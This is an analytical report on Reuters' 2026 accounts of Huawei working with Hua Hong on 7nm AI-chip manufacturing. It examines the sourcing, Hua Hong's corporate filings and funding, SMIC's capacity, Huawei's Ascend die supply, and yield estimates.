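# Huawei's collaboration with Hua Hong on 7nm AI chip manufacturing

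## What Reuters reported about Huawei and Hua Hong

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs artificial intelligence (AI) chips called Ascend, which Chinese firms use in place of the Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict. Like most chip designers, Huawei relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, for volume production. For several years that foundry was SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), the largest in China. On 16 March 2026 Reuters reported that the state-owned Hua Hong Group of Shanghai, China's second-largest chipmaker, had developed manufacturing technology good enough for AI chips, and that Huawei had been collaborating on it. Six weeks later Reuters reported that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

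Neither Huawei nor Hua Hong answered Reuters' questions, and neither story gave Huawei's reason for wanting a second Chinese foundry. Any explanation is therefore an inference.

The technology is 7-nanometre (7nm), which is the name of a generation of chipmaking processes and not a measurement of any one part of the chip. Smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same area. According to a classification in a 2026 filing published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), processes of 7nm and below are used for AI accelerators, high-performance processors and the main chips of flagship phones. 7nm is old by world standards, having entered commercial production in 2018. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* places the Taiwanese foundry TSMC three full generations ahead. But 7nm is still close to the best available to Huawei, which the research group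 Epoch AI describes as stuck on processes of the 5nm to 7nm class.

Hua Hong is a less obvious partner than its rank in China suggests, because its 2025 revenue came from older kinds of chip. SMIC is the world's third-largest foundry, with about $9.3 billion of revenue in 2025, and Hua Hong is the sixth, with $4.5 billion, according to market figures that heise online cites. Hua Hong's most advanced factory, Fab 6 in Shanghai, was making 22nm and 28nm chips when Reuters published its story.

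### How Huawei came to depend on SMIC

Until 2020 Huawei sent its most advanced designs to TSMC, the world's largest foundry. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which meant that exporters needed a US licence to supply it. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, traces Huawei's rise to the centre of the state's chipmaking effort to those sanctions. But the listing did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to foreign companies that used American chipmaking tools to make chips to Huawei's designs. Every advanced foundry uses such tools. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that and made its last shipments in September.

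Huawei had expected the rule. Huawei Update, a site that follows the company, reposted a Reuters report from before the change, in which a person familiar with the matter said Huawei used to work with top manufacturers and had thought SMIC "just second-tier". The person said Huawei was now moving resources to SMIC to speed up its help. This is a precedent of sorts for the Hua Hong story, in that Huawei was giving technical help to a weaker Chinese foundry while moving orders there.

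The 2020 rule also applied to SMIC, which owned American tools too, but SMIC later made Huawei's chips anyway. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7nm processor that Huawei designed and SMIC manufactured, according to Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only real hope for homegrown AI hardware in volume* reports that SMIC made the Ascend 910B AI chip and the phone processor at the same factory, on the same process, so Huawei had to choose between them and put the Ascend first. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SMIC produces all of Huawei's high-volume chips, including phone processors and Ascend. TrendForce, a market research company, relayed a press report that Huawei was the largest customer for SMIC's 7nm lines.

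SMIC made relatively few Ascend 910B chips without defects early on, according to the newsletter article *Huawei rises as key AI chip supplier amid U.S. export bans*. The share of chips that work is called the yield. TechPowerUp later relayed a Financial Times report that the yield on Ascend chips had doubled within a year, from 20% to 40%, which still left more than half of them faulty.

The word "depend" needs some qualification. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* calls SMIC Huawei's main partner, but reports that Huawei's output plans for 2025 and 2026 counted dies it already had in stock as well as dies still to come. Huawei also has ties to several smaller chipmakers in southern China. Still, no Chinese foundry other than SMIC was making 7nm chips in commercial quantities, which is why the March report was news.

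### The March claims and the people behind them

All of Reuters' sources for the March story declined to be named because the information was not meant to be public. The number of sources per claim varies a good deal, and later retellings tend to leave this out.

| Claim in the report of 16 March 2026 | Reuters' sources |
|---|---|
| Huali Microelectronics, the group's contract chipmaking business, is readying a 7nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four people |
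| Huawei has been collaborating with the chipmaker on the 7nm technology | Three |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026, with more to follow | Two |
| Biren, a Chinese chip designer, is using the 7nm line for tape-out | One |
| Research on 7nm began at Fab 6 in 2025, with support from Chinese toolmakers including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier | One "separate source" |

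The wording suggests that the three sources, the two and the one are all among the original four, and that the separate source is a fifth person. Four people who agree are a fairly solid basis for a news report, but readers cannot know whether the four are independent, since they may work for the same company or have heard the same briefing.

The best-supported claim is only that Huali was "readying" a process. Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips at the time, and repeated this at the end of April. Reuters also stated in a subheading that test production was under way, but the only evidence it gave below that of any company's chips on the line was a sentence about Biren, based on one person's account. Biren designs graphics processors of the kind used for AI, and lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023. Tape-out, when a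 designer sends a finished design to the factory to be made as a prototype, comes before mass production, sometimes long before, and the prototype may fail.

Factory capacity is usually measured in wafers per month, and a few thousand is a small number. TSMC processes around 1.3 million a month across all its chip generations, old and new, according to heise online. A few thousand is more significant for a Chinese 7nm line, because China's total output of advanced chips was also small. The number of working chips also depends on the yield. For illustration, if a wafer held 80 large AI dies and the line ran 3,000 wafers a month, the factory would get 48,000 working dies a month at a 20% yield and 96,000 at 40%. Reuters could not determine Hua Hong's manufacturing efficiency, so its report can't be used to choose between such figures.

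Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had reached 7nm. The group had no public record of making chips finer than 22nm. Heise online thought it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process, which would considerably shorten development, but this was a guess without a source.

The third gap concerns the main equipment suppliers. It is not known whether Hua Hong uses the same ASML machines as SMIC, and the Dutch company told Reuters that it does not comment on deliveries. SMIC makes its 7nm chips with immersion lithography, which prints circuit patterns with ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML is not allowed to sell China its EUV lithography machines, which print finer patterns using light of a much shorter wavelength. Without them, a foundry has to build up each of the finest patterns in several rounds of printing and etching (multiple patterning), and each extra round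 can introduce defects. Analysts told Reuters that SMIC's yields had stayed weak.

The remark about SiCarrier fills only a little of this gap. The separate source told Reuters that SiCarrier had tested its equipment in 2025 at a facility in Shenzhen, far from Fab 6. Reuters did not report whether SiCarrier was only supporting research or also supplying machines for the production line. SiCarrier did not respond either.

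### What the April report added

On 28 April 2026, Reuters published a second story, by Karen Freifeld, mainly about letters in which the US Commerce Department had ordered toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong factories. Freifeld also reported, in one sentence well into the story, that Huawei had been collaborating with Hua Hong and was planning to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. She attributed this to an unspecified number of "other sources", separate from the two who described the letters. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond.

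The April claim that Huawei plans to move production to Hua Hong suggests that Huawei intends to be a customer. In March, three people had described Huawei as a collaborator on technology, and nobody had described it as a customer. The only company Reuters named as putting a design on the new line was Biren, which competes with Huawei in AI chips. Those facts were equally consistent with Huawei planning to buy chips from Hua Hong, helping because the government wanted more domestic 7nm capacity, or wanting a factory where it could prove the tools of a company it backs.

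The stronger claim, that Huawei meant to move part of its Ascend production, has weaker sourcing. Freifeld cites three people for the collaboration but does not say how many support this claim. They described a plan, and Freifeld mentions no signed order or date. Nor does Freifeld specify how much of the production Huawei meant to move or which Ascend chip it had in mind.

Huawei's latest Ascend chips use SMIC's N+3 process, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. N+3 is an enhanced form of 7nm intended to perform like 5nm. If that is right, and if Hua Hong's first process is an ordinary 7nm one, the obvious candidates for production there would be older Ascend designs, or new ones that Huawei designs specifically for Hua Hong. This is an inference from the two reports, and neither Reuters nor Nikkei Asia makes it.

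"Move" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that Huawei intends to take orders away from SMIC, or that SMIC's lines will stay full with orders from Huawei or other customers while Huawei's additional orders go to Hua Hong. These possibilities would affect SMIC very differently and suggest different motives for Huawei. The sentence doesn't make clear which one the sources meant.

### Whether anyone else has confirmed it

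The closest thing to independent support for Reuters' report is an earlier story by Nikkei Asia. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) summarised that story on 25 February, almost three weeks before Reuters published its own report. Three people told Nikkei Asia that Hua Hong, previously a maker of mature chips, had joined SMIC's efforts to make advanced ones. One of them said Huawei had provided some technical support.

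Reuters and Nikkei Asia, each citing its own sources, both describe Hua Hong moving into advanced chips with Huawei's help. That makes the collaboration the best-supported part of the story after the existence of the 7nm effort itself. The two reports may still share a source, since everyone cited in them is anonymous. Unlike Reuters' report, Nikkei Asia's doesn't mention a 7nm line at Huali, a capacity figure for Hua Hong or a plan by Huawei to move production. It names Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's publicly traded foundry, while Reuters names its sister company Huali.

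Nikkei Asia's sources also traced the initiative to the government, saying Hua Hong joined in because central and local authorities were demanding that the country's main chipmakers produce more advanced chips. Two people said the national goal was to raise output from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years (the article does not state the period for these figures, though the industry normally counts wafers per month). Two people with knowledge of the matter also said the authorities play a key role in deciding how much capacity each chip designer gets. If so, the state may have partly determined Huawei's choice of foundry. This does not contradict Reuters, which did not report who took the initiative.

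Most of the other coverage adds no evidence, though readers could easily mistake it for independent reporting. Newspapers reprinted Reuters' text, as in Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), and technology sites rewrote it. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* cites only Reuters for its account of Hua Hong, but its headline presents 7nm manufacturing as already achieved, while Reuters' sources had described it as in preparation. The article also states the Biren claim as fact, without mentioning that it came from a single source. The Star's headline for the April story, *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China*, confuses chips with the tools for making them.

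The Commerce Department's letters are a different sort of evidence because they reflect a belief that US officials acted on. According to Freifeld's two sources, the officials thought the two factories might make China's most sophisticated chips. The officials may have had their own intelligence, but the April story doesn't rule out that they had also read Reuters' March report.

As of early December 2026, the companies do not seem to have confirmed, denied or corrected the reporting. Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose 12% on the day of the March report, which shows only that investors believed it. An executive came closest to the subject in May, on the company's first-quarter results call. The Chinese investor account 業績會第一現場 (2026) posted a machine transcript of the call in *華虹半導體2026Q1業績直播*. When an analyst asked about equipment deliveries, Bai Peng, the chairman and president, replied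 that US export controls had not affected purchases for Fab 9B, a factory under construction in Wuxi, whatever the press had reported over the previous couple of months.

Bai's answer does not amount to a denial, because it was about a factory that will mostly make 40nm chips, in a different city from the one where Reuters places the 7nm work. Huali also did not yet belong to Hua Hong Semiconductor, the company whose results Bai was presenting. Hua Hong Semiconductor had announced in December 2025 that it would buy a controlling stake in Huali, but it completed the share issue for the purchase only in September 2026, according to *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026), which uses the listed company's new name, Hua Hong Grace.

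## Which Hua Hong company and factory are involved

In its March report, Reuters connected the 7nm work with a business deal. Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed foundry, was buying Huali Microelectronics and planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan alongside the purchase. The Huali it bought makes nothing finer than 40nm, because Huali's shareholders had split off the rest of the company almost seven months before Reuters published. The deal documents therefore don't support the conclusion, easily drawn from the report, that the listed company was about to own the 7nm line and that its new investors would pay for it.

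### The companies under Hua Hong Group

The city of Shanghai controls Hua Hong Group through its state-assets regulator, and the group controls the listed company Hua Hong Semiconductor. Before the deal, Hua Hong Semiconductor had five factories: the older Fabs 1, 2 and 3 in Shanghai, and Fabs 7 and 9 in Wuxi. At the end of 2025, they could together process the equivalent of 216,000 12-inch wafers per month. They mainly make memory, power and analogue chips.

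Huali Microelectronics was founded in 2010 and runs Fab 5, at 568 Gaosi Road in Shanghai. Fab 5 can process 38,000 wafers per month on 65/55nm and 40nm processes, and makes chips such as image sensors, radio chips and display drivers. It ran slightly above its nominal capacity in 2025.

Until August 2025, the name Huali covered much more than Fab 5. On 21 August 2025, Huali's shareholders divided the company in two, according to an audit by the accounting firm Da Hua (大华会计师事务所, *上海华力微电子有限公司审计报告*, 2026). Huali kept the Gaosi Road factory. A new company, which Da Hua calls only "Company A", took over Huali's long-term shareholdings in other businesses, with the related assets, debts and staff. Each shareholder's percentage stake was the same in both companies.

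Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, one of the businesses on Company A's side, was a subsidiary of Huali Microelectronics before the split. This may explain why Reuters attributed the 7nm process to Huali Microelectronics. People who dealt with the company before August 2025 would have known all of it as Huali, and may well have kept using the name. This is an inference, but it would reconcile Reuters' account with the filings.

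| Company | Direct or indirect owner | Factories | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong Semiconductor | Hua Hong Group | Fabs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 | 40nm and older |
| Huali Microelectronics | Hua Hong Semiconductor, since September 2026 | Fab 5 | 65/55nm and 40nm |
| Company A | Hua Hong Group | Not disclosed | Below 40nm, with the two companies in the next rows |
| Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing | Company A | Not disclosed; probably Fab 6 | Below 40nm |
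| Company B | Company A | Not disclosed | Below 40nm |

The deal documents do not use the name Fab 6, but its owner must be Company A or one of the two companies it controls, Huali Integrated Circuit and Company B. Fab 6's known products are 22nm and 28nm chips, and according to Llinks (通力律师事务所), the law firm that advised on the deal, these three are the only companies in the group that do foundry work below 40nm.

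Huali Integrated Circuit is the most likely operator. It had a working production line in 2024 and 2025, when it carried out one stage of manufacturing Huali's image sensors. Llinks describes Company A's business only as "integrated-circuit-related". But the filings don't rule out Company B, whose stated business is identical to Huali Integrated Circuit's. They also provide no way to match any company to Fab 8a, the other factory covered by the US letters that Reuters reported in April.

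### What Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange

The best evidence on who makes what is Hua Hong Semiconductor's reply to a regulatory question about competition. When Hua Hong Semiconductor listed in Shanghai in 2023, its parent promised to deal with the overlap between the listed company and Huali, since both sold 65/55nm and 40nm manufacturing. On 2 April 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked whether the parent would still control any competing foundries after the purchase. Hua Hong Semiconductor replied in May, under the Chinese name it then used, 华虹半导体 (2026).

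It told the exchange that the group would have two foundry businesses, divided at 40nm. The listed company would run processes at 40nm and older, mostly "specialty" ones, which add features such as memory or high-voltage components to a chip. Company A and its subsidiaries would run processes below 40nm, mostly "logic" ones, which are designed for smaller and faster transistors. Both would offer logic and radio chips, but the listed company's would be slow, low-power ones for products like Bluetooth devices, while Company A's customers wanted higher performance and clock speeds.

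Hua Hong Semiconductor gave several reasons why the two businesses could not compete. A foundry sets a factory's range of processes when it plans the building, and going below 40nm requires simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. An advanced line could make older chips, but not economically. Customers can't easily switch either, because they design each chip using a process design kit, the set of rules and component models for a particular process. A chip designed for a 90nm process can't be made on a line that runs a different one.

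These arguments are sound but limited, and Llinks agreed that the two sides do not compete. But Llinks relied heavily on documents and confirmations from Hua Hong Group and the listed company, so its opinion adds little independent evidence about what happens inside Company A's factories.

Hua Hong Semiconductor does not mention a 7nm process in the part of the reply that describes this division. "Below 40nm" covers Fab 6's existing chips as well as anything more advanced, so the wording does not show whether a 7nm line exists. Under this division, such a line would belong to Company A, outside the listed company.

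The exchange also asked the deal's financial adviser, the investment bank Guotai Haitong, to check whether the media had raised doubts about the transaction. The bank found none, although two months earlier Reuters had connected the deal with 7nm chips. The two may be consistent, since Reuters had not questioned the terms or legality of the purchase. The bank's answer therefore can't be taken as a denial of the 7nm report.

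### The purchase and the 7.56 billion yuan

On 29 August 2025, eight days after the split, Hua Hong Semiconductor's board approved the plan to buy Huali. The valuation date was 31 August, so the appraisers' figure of 8.48 billion yuan covers Fab 5's business but not the companies that had gone to Company A.

The board settled the terms on 31 December. Hua Hong Semiconductor would buy 97.4988% of Huali for 8.268 billion yuan, and a subsidiary already owned the rest. The sellers were Hua Hong Group and three state-backed investment funds. Guotai Haitong's May 2026 report, 国泰海通 (2026), shows that they would all be paid entirely in new shares, so the purchase itself gave Hua Hong Group no cash to spend on Fab 6.

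Shareholders approved the deal in February 2026. China's securities regulator approved it on 8 July, according to 第一财经's *华虹宏力：发行股份购买华力微97.4988%股权获证监会批复* (2026), and Hua Hong Semiconductor completed the share issue for the purchase in September.

Hua Hong Semiconductor raised the cash later, from other investors. On 4 December it announced that it had sold 59 million new shares at 128.06 yuan each, according to 金融界's *华虹宏力(01347)完成非公开发行5900.58万股人民币股份 募资净额约74.96亿元* (2026). The sale raised 7.556 billion yuan, or 7.496 billion after costs, from 24 investors, none of them affiliated with Hua Hong. They paid almost three times the 43.34 yuan per share that the August 2025 plan had set for the sellers of Huali. 国泰海通 (2026), Guotai Haitong's report on the completed deal, confirms the earlier price.

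The exchange had asked what the money was for. In its answer to question 9, Hua Hong Semiconductor gave this breakdown:

| Planned use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| A new line at Huali for finishing image sensors | 2,530 |
| Replacing and upgrading Huali's existing equipment | 765 |
| Developing a process for power-management chips at Huali | 562 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |

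None of this is for a 7nm process. The largest project is for back-side illumination, a way of building camera chips so that light reaches the sensor without first passing through the wiring. Huali can't do this step and has been paying Huali Integrated Circuit to do it. Hua Hong Semiconductor expects the new line to be ready in 2027 and to return only 4.47% a year, partly because it will serve Huali's own products rather than outside customers.

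Some of this project's money does go to Company A's side of the group, because Huali plans to buy used equipment from Huali Integrated Circuit. The equipment originally cost 559 million yuan, about 7% of the total raised, but the price may be lower because the machines have lost value. Huali Integrated Circuit used these machines only for Huali's chips, so removing them might free factory space for something else. Hua Hong Semiconductor doesn't mention any plan for that space, and says the sale is meant to end a regular payment between related companies.

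Hua Hong Semiconductor restricted working capital, the least specific item, to itself and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which excludes Company A. It also has large cash needs of its own. Before counting this money, it forecast a shortfall of 14.9 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, mostly because of factory spending and debt repayments. The budget for Fab 9B alone is 49.2 billion yuan.

The link Reuters drew between the purchase and the 7nm work is weak. Both involve companies called Huali, but the buyer did not acquire the business that would contain a 7nm line, and the stated uses of the money do not include one.

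### Who may have paid for Fab 6 and Fab 8a

Huali's history before the split provides better evidence on funding. State-backed shareholders put new capital into the company in November 2023 and again in April 2025. Guotai Haitong's May report gives the percentage each shareholder held afterwards, but not the sums invested. The sums can be estimated because two shareholders added nothing, and their percentages fell as the total capital grew.

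One of these was the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. It held 8.8 billion yuan of Huali's registered capital, the amount that shareholders have formally committed to a company. Its stake was 39.87% in 2019, 30.98% after the 2023 increase and 15.72% after the 2025 increase. Dividing 8.8 billion by each percentage gives total registered capital of about 22.1 billion, 28.4 billion and 56.0 billion yuan. The same calculation gives the same totals for the other shareholder that added nothing, a subsidiary of Hua Hong Semiconductor.

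Registered capital thus grew by roughly 6.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 27.6 billion in 2025. Hua Hong Group accounted for about 20 billion of the 2025 increase. Most of the rest came from a chip fund that Shanghai state companies had started in 2024, and a smaller part came from the second phase of China's national chip fund, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance.

Huali kept about 2 billion yuan of this registered capital in the split, which leaves about 54 billion, or 96%, for Company A. These figures don't measure cash spent, since the shareholders negotiated what they paid for their stakes and the money may have gone to several projects. Still, they suggest that the state put far more into the advanced side of the group than Hua Hong Semiconductor raised in December.

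The timing of the April 2025 increase also fits, since one of Reuters' sources said 7nm research began at Fab 6 that year. But the filings do not give the purpose of either increase. The money could have paid for 7nm equipment, more 28nm and 22nm capacity, Fab 8a or old debts. No public document appears to state who paid for Fab 8a or how much it cost.

Hua Hong Semiconductor's accounts probably mention Company A under another name. In its half-year report, filed under its new Chinese name, 华虹宏力 (2026), the company discloses a minority stake in "Company One", whose real name it withholds as a trade secret. The original cost of that stake works out at 1,349 million yuan, and that of the company's small holding in Huali at 51 million. They add up to exactly 1.4 billion, the amount the subsidiary had invested in Huali before the split. Company One is therefore almost certainly Company A, although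 Hua Hong Semiconductor doesn't confirm it.

If so, the listed company still owns about 2.5% of the business that would contain the 7nm line. It valued this stake at 2.93 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and 4.51 billion six months later, without having invested any more. Those figures imply that all of Company A was worth about 117 billion yuan in December and 180 billion in June, compared with 8.48 billion for Huali. This estimate is crude because a small stake is not always worth its proportional share of a company. The notes to the accounts do not explain the increase, which could reflect higher prices for chip companies generally as much as progress at Fab 6.

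At that valuation, Company A would have been a very large purchase for Hua Hong Semiconductor, whose shareholders' equity was about 45 billion yuan at the end of 2025. That may be why it was left out of the deal. Keeping Company A separate also limits what the group has to publish about its advanced factories, and may give the listed company some distance from US restrictions on them. The only reason Hua Hong Semiconductor gave the exchange was the difference in technology.

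The listed company's accounts are of little use for following the 7nm project. They would not include Company A's sales in revenue or its equipment purchases in capital spending. Even the 1.58 billion yuan gain on Company One was not included in the half-year profit of 399 million yuan, because accounting rules let a company record changes in the value of such long-term stakes separately. Information about spending on Fab 6 is more likely to come from Hua Hong Group, the state funds or the equipment suppliers.

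## The view that SMIC cannot make enough chips for Huawei

The simplest explanation for Huawei's interest in Hua Hong is that Huawei can sell more AI chips than SMIC can make. This is an inference, but it fits much of the 2026 trade press coverage of a shortage of 7nm capacity in China. The main doubt is whether Huawei is shorter of processors or memory. An Ascend chip needs both, and if memory is scarcer, a second foundry would only give Huawei more dies that it couldn't finish.

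### Demand for Ascend chips

Huawei could not supply all its customers in the second half of 2026. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in late August that the 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of the previous year, had sold out. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a Bloomberg report from September that The Straits Times (2026) carried, said that limited production capacity was stopping Huawei from meeting demand. The report does not specify whether the constraint was in processors, memory or packaging, and this explanation depends on which it was.

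According to the same report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's order alone would take about half of them.

Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage at which an AI model processes the user's input. The 950DT is for decode, the stage at which the model produces its answer, and has much faster memory. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, gave the dates for their successors at the company's conference in Shanghai on 17 September. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also covers the two later generations. The other details below are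 from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Launch | SMIC process |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | N+3 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | N+3 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Probably N+4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Not known |

Wang also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems of many linked AI chips, to more than 370 customers. He did not break the figure down, and it does not show how much demand Huawei failed to meet.

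US policy adds to this demand. Nvidia's Blackwell processors are not directly available in China, and smugglers bring in only modest numbers of its best chips, according to The Straits Times. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. More restrictions may follow. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, notes that in November the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, claimed growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips have few alternatives, and nearly all the domestic ones depend on SMIC.

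### How much SMIC can make

Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Cambricon alone was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC could give it more wafers only by rebalancing its commitments to other important customers. Huawei's phone processors also compete with its Ascend AI chips for the same production lines. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought SMIC was giving Ascend a fairly small share because the smaller phone chips were better business while yields were poor.

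SMIC's published figures show a busy company. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that it ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports a rise to 97.3% in the third. Both figures cover all of SMIC's factories, not just its 7nm lines. SMIC calculates them by dividing all the wafers it produced in the quarter by its estimated capacity for that quarter.

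SMIC's total capacity was about 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers per month, equal in area to about 496,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. Estimates of its 7nm capacity range from under 20,000 to about 60,000 12-inch wafers per month, or between 4% and 12% of the total. If every other line had been exactly full in the third quarter, the 7nm lines could have been two-thirds idle at the low estimate or one-fifth idle at the high one. This is unlikely, but it is consistent with the company-wide utilization figure.

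SMIC's comments on the third quarter also point to older chips. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. The examples in Ma's account are specialised memory chips, controllers and BCD chips, which mostly manage power. These go into AI servers alongside the processor. According to 第一财经, Zhao attributed the higher utilisation to urgent orders, for which SMIC had cut back on wafers for its own engineering work. Hua Hong's utilisation was even higher, at nearly 103% in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), and it was not selling any 7nm chips at the time. The boom in older chips is therefore enough to explain why both companies' factories were full.

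Prices are similarly hard to interpret. SMIC's average price per wafer rose by about 5.7% in the second quarter, and AnySilicon reports that management had negotiated higher prices where capacity was particularly tight. That could mean 7nm capacity, but it could equally mean capacity for power chips. The average rose another 1.8% in the third quarter, to around $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, partly because of the mix of chips SMIC was making.

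Zhao's forecast supports the capacity explanation better than his results do. He said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028. By then, he said, the supply of memory for AI might roughly match demand, but computing chips might still be scarce. SMIC sells capacity, so it benefits if customers believe this forecast, though believing it also gives them a reason to look for a second foundry early.

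Direct estimates of 7nm capacity vary widely. The lowest is Nikkei Asia's figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers for all of China, compared with a national goal of 100,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives no unit of time for these figures, but adds that some sources described a plan for another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 wafers must be monthly, because a yearly output of that size would leave almost nothing for AI chips once Huawei's phone processors were made. Epoch AI gives the area of one recent Huawei phone processor as 137 mm², and about 460 dies of that size fit on a 12-inch wafer. If 70% of them worked, the yield Epoch AI assumes in an illustration, 20,000 wafers would produce 6.4 million phone processors. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, though not all of them need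 a 7nm chip. If the figure is monthly, the 2030 plan would mean adding roughly as much capacity as SMIC has in total today, all of it for advanced chips. TrendForce notes doubts about whether China can get the equipment.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher. In September 2025 it put SMIC's capacity for 7nm and better at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Part of the gap may arise because Nikkei Asia's sources described output, while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, which a factory may not fully use. The two may also define "advanced" differently. But a threefold gap is too large to attribute confidently to these differences, and how short of wafers Huawei is depends heavily on which estimate is right.

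### The stock of TSMC-made dies

Until 2026, Huawei depended less on SMIC's output than its Ascend chip sales suggest, because many of the chips contained dies made by TSMC. Despite the 2020 US rule, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, an intermediary that Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million of these dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a lower figure of more than 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which cited government sources. A 910C joins two dies in one package, so 2 million dies could make a million 910Cs. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% survived packaging, which would leave 750,000.

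Huawei had probably used most of its stock of TSMC dies by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest in both years were all 910Bs, these shipments would have used about 2.4 million dies, allowing for packaging losses on the 910C. Some of those dies came from SMIC, so Huawei could have more TSMC dies left than its original stock minus 2.4 million. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and in Epoch AI's model they run out sometime that year, though neither organization has inspected Huawei's inventory.

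Huawei now has to find wafers in China for dies that it used to take from storage, which is one of the stronger facts supporting the capacity explanation. If SMIC gets 80 dies of this size from a wafer and 40% of them work, replacing a million TSMC dies takes about 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 per month for a year. That is close to the "few thousand" wafers per month that Reuters' sources gave as the initial size of Hua Hong's line. The match may be a coincidence, but even a small line could fill a real gap in Huawei's supply.

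### What Hua Hong's line could add

The number of dies on a round wafer is roughly

N ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first part divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second takes away the incomplete dies around the edge. A 12-inch wafer is 300mm across, and Epoch AI gives the area of each 910C die as about 665 mm², so the formula gives 106 − 26, or 80 dies. For the Ascend 950, whose two dies are only about 400 mm² each, it gives 143.

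A smaller die also has a better chance of working. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies that escape them all is

Y = exp(−A·D)

Yield therefore falls exponentially as the die gets larger. In Epoch AI's example, a process on which 70% of phone processors work would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies for the 950, which relies on SMIC much more than the 910C did.

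The table assumes Hua Hong's line runs 3,000 wafers per month. The 20% and 40% yields were reported for Ascend chips at SMIC, and 60% is an optimistic case. The last two columns apply the same defect density to a die the size of the 950's.

| Yield on a 910C die | Defects per cm² | Good 910C dies per month | Two-die 910Cs per month | Yield on a 400 mm² die | Two-die chips of 950 size per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
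| 20% | 0.24 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 38% | 81,000 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 96,000 | 48,000 | 58% | 124,000 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 144,000 | 72,000 | 74% | 158,000 |

These numbers don't account for chips lost in packaging. If a quarter fail at that stage, the middle row falls to about 430,000 910Cs a year, or 1.1 million chips of the 950's size. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, counting both versions, so a line that looks tiny compared with TSMC could in principle match Huawei's entire output of its newest AI chip.

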